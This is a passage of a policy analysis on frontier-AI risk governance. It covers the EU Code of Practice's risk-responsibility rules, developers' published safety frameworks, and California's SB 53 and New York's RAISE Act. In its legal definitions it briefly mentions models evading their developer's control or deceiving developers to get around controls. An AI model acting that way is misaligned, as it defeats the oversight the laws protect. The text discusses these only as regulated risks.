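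The measure does not specify what happens if the head of research and the risk executive disagree, and it gives the risk executive no veto. Measure 4.2 bars the company from going ahead if it has not found the risk acceptable, but lets the company choose who decides that. Where both executives report to the chief executive, the chief executive would presumably settle the dispute, much as at OpenAI under its April 2025 framework. The presumed structure therefore guarantees that someone senior can argue against a release and that the directors have their own source of information, but it leaves the decision with the people who run the business.

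### Resources and the freedom to object

A risk executive can do little without staff and other resources. Measure 8.2 therefore requires the company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of people, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge to everyone with a responsibility under Measure 8.1. The amounts have to be "appropriate" for the risks of the company's models, but the measure sets no minimum headcount or budget.

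The Code is more specific about the teams that run the full evaluations before a release. They must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. Appendix 3.4 lists three signs of such a background: a PhD or equivalent research experience relevant to the risk, a published evaluation method that the person helped to design, or three years' work in a directly relevant field. The teams need enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated tests, and enough engineering support to check whether a low score is genuine. Where appropriate, they must also have access to the model's internal workings, such as its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and its written reasoning.

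These requirements make it difficult for a company to hand the testing to its legal department. Computing power also belongs on the list, because evaluations need the same scarce hardware as training and serving customers, and a unit that has to wait for it can test less before a launch.

Measure 8.3 calls for a "healthy risk culture" and gives examples of signs that a company has one. In such a company, leaders explain the framework to staff, people can challenge decisions about risk, and anonymous surveys show that employees know where to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so. The company acts on internal reports and reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year. Its risk assessors have incentives to reach an unbiased view and enough independence to do so.

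The last example is non-retaliation, meaning that a company should not punish anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that the person reasonably believes to be true. The Code counts dismissal, demotion, legal action, poor performance reviews and a hostile working environment as retaliation. Poor reviews may matter most to testers whose managers are waiting to ship a model. However, the Code lists non-retaliation as an indicator, and the binding duty is the looser one of taking appropriate measures to promote a healthy culture.

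Firmer protection has to come from legislation. The Code does not change the EU's whistleblower directive, which the AI Act applies to breaches of the Act. The experts who led the drafting thought that the existing protections had gaps. They recommended that the AI Office open its own channel for disclosures about AI, where people could report anonymously and have the same rights as those who report to national authorities, including deadlines for a response and clear rules on trade secrets. Two months later, California put whistleblower protections into law with SB 53.

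### The three-lines model and its record in finance

Banks and airlines commonly divide risk management in much the same way, under what they call the three lines of defence. The Institute of Internal Auditors published the best-known version in 2013 and revised it in 2020. The first line makes the products and manages their risks. The second line gives the first line expert help, and monitors and challenges it. The third line, internal audit, examines the work of the other two and reports to the board.

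Commitment 8 closely resembles the three lines of defense model, though it does not mention it. Ownership corresponds to the first line, support and monitoring to the second, assurance to the third, and oversight to the board. Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, proposed this structure for AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), well before work on the Code began. He found no public sign that large technology companies or research labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind used the model, although the large companies had internal auditors. In his view, those auditors tended to neglect risks to society, and the labs would have to create an audit function from scratch.

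Finance has used the model longest. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision, suggested something similar in 1999, and the first explicit mention was probably in a British regulator's 2003 report. Widespread failures of risk management helped cause the financial crisis of 2007–2008, after which banking regulators began to recommend the model and companies adopted it on a large scale. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% reported that their organisation had implemented it. Among financial institutions the figure was 96%.

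Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk, and companies' adoption of it is not evidence that it does. The research he did find concerns only internal audit. In one survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units. The sample was small, and the survey measured opinion. He considers the scandals that the model failed to prevent weak evidence against it, because the companies may have applied it badly.

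Schuett's collection of criticisms from the banking literature is more useful than the statistics because it identifies where the structure tends to fail. The first line earns more by taking risks than by reducing them. The second line is often so close to the profit-makers that it comes to share their attitudes, or it lacks the skill to challenge them. It may also not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. Internal audit depends on the ability of individual auditors, and other studies have found that it intervenes too late or sides with management. Because so many people are responsible, each may assume that someone else is dealing with a problem.

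Schuett took these as reasons to implement the model carefully, and he warned that lessons from finance may not carry over to companies built around research. Still, the second line can have too little independence or too little expertise, and both faults are especially relevant to AI developers. Fixing one may worsen the other, because moving risk staff away from the business makes them freer to object but takes them further from the work they have to understand.

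### Helping research teams and judging their models

A frontier-risk unit looks like a second line, because the presumed structure puts risk assessment under support and monitoring, but its daily work overlaps with the first line's. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4 during its training. Such testing depends on cooperation with the researchers building the model. Drawing out a model's full ability, as the Code requires, also takes many of the same skills as improving it.

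The conflict arises when the same people help a team and judge its work. A unit may advise a research team on safeguards and then have to report that the safeguards it recommended are inadequate. It may also find a problem late in the schedule, when its colleagues need a quick answer and it will need their help with the next model. The Code does not remove this conflict. It combines "support" and "monitoring" in a single responsibility and requires only that the executive who holds it does not also run part of the business.

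Supporters of formal separation can point to banks' experience. If the head of research sets testers' pay and decides their promotions, testers may be penalised for a result that delays a launch, even if nobody tells them to change it. A separate executive can protect them from this and take an unwelcome result to the directors. Separation also makes it harder for a company to quietly cut the testing budget to finish a model, because another executive has to defend that budget and the directors have to oversee it.

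The argument against separation is that a unit outside research may end up reading about models instead of working on them. It would receive summaries of a training run and might not know which snapshot to ask for. It would have to ask another department for light tests at trigger points during training. The unit could produce every document the Code requires and still miss an unexpected ability that someone on the training team noticed in passing. This is the most plausible way the structure could turn a technical unit into a compliance function.

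Schuett advised AI companies not to give the second line's duties to their technical safety, ethics, policy or governance teams, because in practice these teams rarely saw themselves as responsible for risk management. He recommended risk managers and legal and compliance staff instead. His reason has weakened since 2022, when no developer had a responsible scaling policy, because by 2025 several companies had staff whose explicit job was to assess catastrophic risk. Following his advice now could leave the judgment to people who depend on the researchers to explain the results, the same expertise problem that banks had.

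The Code's requirement is narrower than either side's position. The risk executive must be separate from research and product development, but Measure 8.1 does not specify where in the company the testers work. A company could keep them alongside the researchers and have them send their findings to the risk executive. Anthropic had a partial version of this arrangement in 2025, when a second group criticised the Frontier Red Team's findings on Claude Opus 4.

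This arrangement keeps the unit close to the technical work and gives it a way to bypass the head of research. But the testers would still have a manager in research, so their independence would depend on who controls their pay, reviews and computing budget. Measures 8.2 and 8.3 of the Code cover these points only in general terms. The banking record supports separating the executive more than moving the whole unit, because it includes failures of expertise as well as independence.

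### Five developers compared with the Code in November 2025

It is easier to establish how far companies were from the presumed structure at the start than which structure works best. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, July 2025) matched excerpts from companies' public documents to each safety and security measure in the Code's third draft. The Future of Life Institute later compared companies' published frameworks with the final Code, including its rules on decisions and responsibility.

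The comparison comes from the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which used evidence available up to 8 November. The institute covered eight companies but found no published safety framework for the three Chinese ones, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The table condenses its entries for the other five.

| Company and framework | Who decides on a release | Support and monitoring | Audit | Oversight |
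|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Responsible Scaling Officer | Audits of the security programme | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Company leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation | Safety Advisory Group | Outside audits of security controls | Board's Safety and Security Committee |
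| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, September 2025, with governance entries from version 2.0 | Internal councils approve response plans | AGI Safety Council reviews how the framework is working | Appears only as an example of a safeguard | The same councils |
| Meta, version 1.1, July 2025 | A leadership team, membership unclear | Unclear | None mentioned | Unclear |
| xAI, August 2025 | Not defined | Designated risk owners but no monitoring body | None mentioned | None identified |

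OpenAI and Anthropic came closest to the Code's division of responsibility, because their frameworks named both a source of internal challenge and a board-level body. The match was still loose, since Anthropic's board and trust had no vote on a release and OpenAI's leadership appointed its own advisers. The institute's entries do not show which of Google DeepMind's councils could stop a release against executives' wishes.

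At Meta, the research and product teams that owned a model were the first to review its risk assessment results, and a multidisciplinary group joined them when needed. The leadership team could then approve the release, ask for more testing or halt it. xAI's framework included ways to limit harm after release, such as restricting functions to trusted users or shutting systems down temporarily, but it also allowed that the benefits of releasing a model might outweigh the risks shown by a particular benchmark. The institute took this to mean that a bad test result would not automatically stop a release. That is hard to reconcile with Measure 4.2, unless xAI could show that the remaining risk was acceptable by criteria it had already set.

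Assurance was the largest gap. None of the five frameworks, as the institute describes them, assigned anyone to report to the board on whether the company's overall risk management was adequate. The audits at Anthropic and OpenAI covered security controls. Anthropic's yearly outside review of its procedures came closer but was too narrow to fill the role.

These gaps do not show that companies violated the Code. The institute's paraphrase says signatories "will" separate these roles, but the Code offers this as one way to comply. Meta had not signed the Code, and OpenAI and Anthropic had written their frameworks before the final version appeared. The table therefore mostly records how companies organised themselves under voluntary commitments, which makes it a useful baseline.

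The comparison provides no baseline on two points. Its paraphrase omits the condition that the executive for support and monitoring must not run research or product development, and its entries do not cover whether anyone at the five companies met that condition. It includes a row for Measure 8.2, but the entries contain nothing about budgets, staff numbers or computing power for the people who assess risk, so they do not show whether a company's frontier-risk unit grew or shrank.

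Published frameworks are also an incomplete guide to what companies do. The institute found no internal reporting channel or protection against retaliation in Google DeepMind's framework, but the company had described its whistleblower policy in the institute's survey. Meta did not return the survey. Signatories send the AI Office an unredacted framework, which may describe their governance more fully than the public version.

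The Future of Life Institute's grades add little to the table on this subject. A panel of eight experts gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for their safety frameworks, and Meta and xAI a D+. Risk governance was only one of four indicators behind each grade, the reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute kept each reviewer's grades confidential. The institute also campaigns on AI policy, and another indicator in its index records whether a company endorsed the institute's statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Readers can check the governance entries against the companies' documents, but not the grades.

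The companies had revised their frameworks by the summer of 2026, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still recommended that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It also recommended that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and arrange an independent audit.

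## September 2025: California makes the published framework binding

Less than three months after the Code came out, California took a simpler approach. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework of their own design and to follow it, but it sets no testing cycle or minimum safeguards. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), is sixteen pages long, including some on a planned public computing cluster.

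### Which developers the law covers

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or started training a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can exceed the threshold by continuing to train a model that started out below it. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

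| Duty or sanction | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and comply with it | No | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Basic facts about the model | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Send Cal OES summaries of internal-use risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to Cal OES | Yes | Yes |
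| Make no materially false statements | About catastrophic risk and its management | Also about compliance with the framework |
| Refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to 1 million dollars per violation | No | Yes |

The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law but cannot be fined under that clause.

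Outsiders cannot easily tell which companies count as frontier developers and which as large ones. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. Yet Anthropic had told legislators that the bill would govern "frontier AI developers like Anthropic", in a letter included in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A transparency report need not disclose how much computing power a model took, so outsiders have to rely on estimates.

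The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to the revenue test, arguing that small firms can build models as risky as those of large ones and citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Newsom's working group had also warned against thresholds based on developer size. But dropping the revenue test would not have brought DeepSeek under the law. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) puts the company's latest models below the computing threshold, even though US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

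The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change these definitions. Only the legislature can change them, because the final amendments removed the attorney general's power to do so by regulation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from November 2026, still listed which companies to cover among the choices facing California.

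### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than 1 billion dollars in property damage. The risk can come from developing, storing, using or deploying the model. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

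- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find in substantially similar form outside AI models. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes together with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share value doesn't count as property damage.

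These numbers are far below those that OpenAI used to define severe harm in its April 2025 framework. But the law covers fewer kinds of harm than the Code does, and it leaves out harmful manipulation. The Code's definition of cyber offence includes attacks that a model enables people to carry out, while California's covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an attack directed by a human falls outside California's definition, however large it is. Hundreds of deaths that one model causes through separate channels at different times may also fall outside it, since they might not arise from a single incident.

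A frontier-risk unit that tests how much its model helps human hackers is therefore doing work that California does not clearly require. The company may still promise to do that work in its framework, but it is uncertain whether the state could enforce the promise, because SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks.

### Ten subjects and who has to write about them

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and prominently publish on its website a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. The law does not assign these subjects to particular staff, but the knowledge each one requires suggests who has to contribute.

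| Subject the framework must describe | Who has to supply the content |
|---|---|
| Using national and international standards and industry best practice | Legal and policy staff, with the unit |
| Defining and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities | The unit |
| Applying safeguards on the basis of those assessments | The unit, with product engineers |
| Reviewing assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company | Executives, on the unit's advice |
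| Using third parties to assess risks and safeguards | The unit; lawyers for the contracts |
| Updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new report | Legal staff and the unit |
| Protecting unreleased model weights against theft or tampering | Security staff |
| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | Security, legal staff and the unit |
| Internal governance to make sure all this happens | Executives and legal staff |
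| Assessing and managing risk from internal use, including models that get round oversight | The unit, with researchers |

Only the unit can write the technical core: the thresholds, the choice of outside tests and the assessment of internal use. Applying the thresholds takes testers, even if a lawyer could draft the paragraph describing them. Internal use is the most demanding subject for many companies. The Code requires a full assessment only before a model goes on the market, while a California framework has to explain how the company reviews the risks before it uses a model extensively in-house. The statute does not define "extensively", so each company has to decide what counts.

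The bill gave companies latitude in how much to write under each heading. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told legislators that it prescribed no particular standards and simply required developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), argued that a company could in effect write that it does almost nothing because it considers the risks unimportant. A company with paying customers would be unlikely to publish such a statement, but nothing in the ten subjects clearly rules it out, whereas the Code's compulsory risk tiers would.

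Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year, but the statute requires them to update the frameworks only "as appropriate". Some summaries, including that of Singer and Phillips-Robins, describe this as a yearly update. A company that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

### How a company's own sentence becomes the legal standard

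Suppose a large developer's framework contains the sentence "Before we release a frontier model, an outside evaluator will test whether it helps novices make biological weapons." The evaluator has no free staff that month, a competitor announces a launch, and the developer releases its model without the test.

In 2024 this would have been only a broken promise, and the company could have assessed the harm itself and loosened the rule, as Anthropic did after its policy's first year. Under SB 53 the attorney general can sue, because the penalty clause covers a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The state would have to show that the company made the promise, that the promise applied to this model and that the company did not keep it. It would not have to show that the model was dangerous, that anyone came to harm or that the test was worth running.

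The company would have few formal defences. The act's good-faith exception covers only statements, so it would not excuse a skipped test. Business groups had asked for 60 days to correct a violation, but the final text has no such period. The company could still argue about what its sentence meant, for example whether "an outside evaluator" included a consultant who had read the results.

The company's transparency report must summarise how far outside evaluators took part. Reporting an outside test that never happened would be a false statement and therefore a second violation, while accurately reporting that there was no outside test would give the attorney general evidence of the first violation.

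The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed 1 million dollars for each one. Large developers have at least 500 million dollars in annual revenue, so the maximum for one violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at 10 million. The act doesn't explain how to count violations, so it is unclear whether skipping one test for a model that stays on the market for months counts as one violation or several. Minor lapses could also qualify. Anthropic finished evaluations three days late in 2024, which would arguably have broken its own framework, although a court would presumably set a low penalty. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, so private citizens cannot sue over a breach.

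A competitor whose framework never mentioned outside evaluators could release an equally capable model with no outside test and break no rule. This gives every company a reason to promise less, or to write "where appropriate" after each promise. Lawyers will also want to review a tester's draft plan for the next model, because a court may read it. This provision probably does more than any other in the law to pull frontier-risk units towards compliance work, though it takes away none of their tests.

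A company can also lawfully avoid a test by amending its framework before the release. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that a company can drop a commitment this way even at the expense of public safety. Anthropic's late change to its security standard in May 2025 would have been lawful under SB 53 with a published justification. The act has no criteria for judging whether a justification is good. It also leaves open whether a company may rely on a new version in the weeks before publishing it. The Code is stricter here, since the AI Office receives the explanation and can act on it.

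### What developers publish and what they send to the state

A developer must publish a **transparency report** before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. All frontier developers must report the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use, along with the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under the framework.

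A system card that contains this information is enough, so companies that already published good cards had little to add. The law does change the timing, because a late card, like the one for Gemini 2.5, is now unlawful for a model that SB 53 covers. California also makes more information public than the EU, whose Model Reports are confidential, though the public gets only summaries, without test samples.

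Large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives the office in writing. Before the September amendments, the bill would have made these assessments public. The summaries are now confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, and only staff with a specific need may see them.

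The duty covers assessments the company has carried out, so the content of the summaries depends on how often and how closely the unit examines internal use. Business groups called quarterly reporting unnecessary and worried that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the material. In early 2026 the office had still not released its reporting system and offered only interim contact details, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The article, written for general counsel, lists tasks for the legal department such as keeping a calendar of submissions, deciding which uses count as deployment, and settling what it means to "discover" an incident, since the reporting deadline runs from discovery.

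Developers may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material removed and the reason, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. These grounds for redaction are broader than the Code's exception for documents sent to the AI Office, which covers only national security, but the California documents are public.

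Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

A commenter on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the law creates a perverse incentive to stay silent about catastrophic risk, since a company that never discusses it cannot mislead anyone about it. Others replied that the law requires companies to publish risk assessments anyway and that bad faith is hard to prove. That reply holds for frameworks and transparency reports, but companies can still stay silent in interviews, blog posts and conference talks, where members of frontier-risk units have often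 spoken. A cautious legal department could easily start reviewing those too.

### Protection for employees who report a breach

SB 53 provides for no audits and gives no agency the power to inspect developers, so the state may depend on someone inside a company to report that it skipped a test. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to rest on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

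California labour law already protected employees who report a suspected breach of the law to a government body or a manager. Newsom's working group noted a gap in this protection, because releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy might not be illegal. SB 53 closes the gap for large developers. According to the Institute for Law & AI, breaking the framework is now unlawful, so any employee who has reasonable cause to report a breach, such as a skipped test, is protected.

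The act gives a further right to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may also report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. If a covered employee shows that a report contributed to an action such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

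Members of a frontier-risk unit are the clearest examples of covered employees, but it is uncertain who else qualifies. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the law could be read to cover everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team, and that courts may have to decide. It also calls the maximum fine for retaliation, $10,000, far too small to deter such companies, though an employee who sues successfully could also win damages.

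Large developers must run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. Whoever files a report gets a monthly update on the investigation. The company's officers and directors see the reports and responses every quarter, except for anyone a report accuses. OpenAI and Anthropic already had anonymous channels, but they must now regularly tell their directors what employees report through them. The law does not expressly bar a company from trying to identify who sent a report.

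Much of the criticism of SB 53 concerns how these protections shrank just before the vote. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, a San Francisco Public Press investigation, Winshell (2025) traced the changes to amendments made between 2 and 5 September. Earlier drafts had protected any employee, contractor, board member or officer, and the working group had also recommended covering contractors and third parties. The Signals Network, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers and had backed an early draft, was concerned by the narrowing. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended it as a balance between protecting the public and protecting companies' trade secrets. Senator Wiener told the newspaper that he couldn't recall the details of the late changes, and his office would not name who took part in them.

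Some of this criticism goes too far. Winshell presents the law as giving no protection before harm occurs, outside a narrow exception for predicted catastrophes. But a catastrophic risk is by definition foreseeable, and a covered employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. Most events on the list of critical safety incidents do involve actual harm, but that list determines which employees the act covers, not how early they may speak. The real difficulty is the threshold, because an employee has to judge whether a flaw could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars in damage. The new provision does not protect someone who expects 40 deaths.

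The loss of protection for contractors is a more serious problem for frontier-risk work. Developers hire outsiders to attack their models and check their safeguards, and a framework has to describe how the company uses them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that these testers and auditors now have no protection under the act. The Code does protect outside evaluators from retaliation.

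### Old practice in a new law

One objection to SB 53 is that it only codifies what companies were already doing. The California Legislature partly concedes this in its findings, noting that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice". Anthropic supported the bill partly for this reason, writing that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. A unit that had a framework, wrote system cards and used outside testers in 2025 could have met most of the new requirements without running any new tests.

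According to the same finding, not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently, so reporting had to become mandatory and standardised. Brookings, in *What is California’s AI safety law*, describes the act as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability that others can monitor and enforce. Anthropic argued that, without the law, competition might give companies with ever more powerful models growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

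This reply is stronger on enforcement than on uniformity. Before 2026, a company that missed its own deadline faced criticism, and now it may have to answer to a court. The law standardises the headings but leaves the content to each company. This still helps, because large developers must now describe their internal governance, which xAI's and Meta's 2025 frameworks had left vague. But two companies can fill in the same ten headings with thresholds that nobody can compare. Anthropic's argument has the same limit, since a competitor can no longer stop publishing but can still weaken its safeguards if it publishes the change.

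The effectiveness of enforcement depends on whether anyone checks that companies comply. Ziosi and colleagues describe California's approach as one that trusts companies to design their practices and empowers government bodies to verify the results. However, the statute gives those bodies little new power to verify anything. Cal OES receives reports and the attorney general can sue, but neither has any new power to enter a company, question its testers or test a model. An earlier version of the bill provided for independent audits from 2030, but the September amendments removed them. Those audits would still have checked each company against commitments it had written itself.

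## December 2025 to July 2026: New York and Illinois add supervision and audits

New York and Illinois have each added some of the outside checking that SB 53 lacks. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act puts large developers under the supervision of a state office they pay for, and Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027 and otherwise require much the same documents as SB 53. The federal government has been trying to stop states from regulating AI, so developers can't be sure how long either law will last.

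### How New York rewrote its own law

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. The technology industry lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul proposed changes to scale it back. According to Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, she agreed to sign the original bill and lawmakers agreed to make her changes the following year, an arrangement known in New York as a chapter amendment. Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, and the law firm Davis Polk describes the agreed amendment as a condition of her approval.

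Hochul objected in her signing memorandum that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations" on large models "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the amendment, S8828, on 8 January 2026. Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

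The amendment replaced the whole article that Hochul had signed in December. Summaries of the RAISE Act therefore often contradict each other because they describe different texts. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI laws, labels the bill as enacted but reprints the June text, which no longer applies. The table compares that text with the final version published by the New York State Senate (2026).

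| Provision | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the fullest duties | Those that had spent over 100 million dollars on computing power to train frontier models | Frontier developers whose group had revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous year |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs | Covered if the computing power cost over 5 million dollars | No special rule |
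| Scale of harm | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least 1 billion dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than 1 billion dollars in damage |
| Releasing a model | Banned if it would create an unreasonable risk of such harm | Developer must follow its own framework |
| Responsibility inside the company | Developer must designate senior personnel to ensure compliance | Developer must describe its internal governance |
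| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | No such rule |
| Maximum penalty | 10 million dollars, then 30 million for later violations | 1 million dollars, then 3 million for later violations |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

### What the amendment took out

The most significant provision removed from the June text was the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Suppose a developer's tests show that a model gives novices serious help with a biological weapon, but the result falls just short of the threshold in the company's framework. Under the June text, the attorney general could have argued that releasing the model was still unlawful and asked a court for an injunction. The final act no longer mentions injunctions and, as in California, the developer can release the model if it follows its framework and reports the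 results honestly.

Hochul had a point about specificity, since the June bill did not define an unreasonable risk and developers had not agreed on a definition. A frontier-risk unit could not have known in advance how a court would read its results, and company lawyers would have had a strong reason to control what testers wrote down. Still, courts routinely judge what is reasonable in negligence cases. If someone else misused a model, the bill would have held the developer responsible only if its own activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the misuse was a foreseeable result of those activities, and better design or safeguards could reasonably have prevented it.

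Vagueness is a better reason to define a standard than to drop it. The amendment left the standard out, even though it created an office that could have defined it. The legislature still says in its findings that it hopes developers will take "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but no later section of the act requires it.

The loss of the requirement to name senior personnel probably matters less to frontier-risk units. The June bill did not specify what kind of person should be responsible, so a company could have chosen its general counsel or its head of testing. An earlier print on the New York State Senate's website would have given the requirement more force by having an outside auditor assess whether those people had real power within the company. That print would also have protected employees and contractors who disclosed a serious risk, even if the company had broken no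 law. The legislature passed the bill without the audit or the whistleblower protections, and the amendment did not restore them.

New York has no counterpart to California's special protection for staff who work on critical safety incidents, so testers there must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. In September 2026 the attorney general nevertheless issued an alert urging workers to report dangerous and potentially illegal activity at AI companies, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

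The amendment also narrowed what developers must report. The June bill would have covered events such as the theft of a model's weights or a critical failure of controls if they clearly showed an increased risk, even if nobody was hurt. The final definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The amendment kept the 72-hour reporting deadline.

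These changes would have altered a unit's daily work less than the table suggests. Borgia, a lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, saw many conceptual similarities between the safety protocol in the original June bill and the framework in the final law, though he thought the framework put more emphasis on assessing and reducing risk. Testers would have produced much the same evidence for either, but only the June bill would have let the state use it to argue that the company should not have released the model.

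### An office inside a financial regulator

The final law copies much of SB 53. The two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A large developer can therefore publish one framework for both. New York's law adds more supervision than California's.

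The New York law sets up an office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers. The office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), reports to the head of DFS. In California, reports go instead to Cal OES, an emergency-management agency with no comparable history of overseeing companies.

Large frontier developers must have a current **disclosure statement** on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the company's trading names, its offices in the state and three people who will answer official inquiries. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. A publicly traded developer must list only owners of at least 50%. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes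 owner or the information changes materially.

DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that have filed. The list helps to settle which companies count as large frontier developers, which SB 53 left unclear, though the filings do not show whether a model is safe. A listed company will find it hard to argue that it falls outside the category elsewhere, since the definitions match.

After a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information. A year of these fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer. The attorney general might also treat a missing statement as a failure to submit a required document, which carries the act's higher penalties.

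Large developers also pay a fee to cover the full cost of administering the act. DFS divides this cost among them "in pro rata shares", though the act does not specify what the shares are based on. DFS funds its supervision of banks and insurers in a similar way. The office can therefore grow without competing for tax revenue each year, but because only a few companies qualify, each one's share could rise noticeably if the office hires many specialists.

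The act's **rulemaking** power lets DIGIT adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the act and consider requiring more reporting or publication. The act's examples include information after an incident, plans for sharing information, and sending frameworks to the office. DIGIT could therefore ask for documents that the legislature never listed, and could probably define terms such as the "extensive" internal use that a framework must address. Its authority to set a capability threshold or order a company to add a safeguard is much less clear, because its power to add requirements concerns information.

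Developers also need the office's agreement, but not Cal OES's, to change the quarterly schedule for their summaries of risk from internal use. From 2028, DIGIT must report annually to the governor and legislative leaders on the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies, and may recommend changes to the act.

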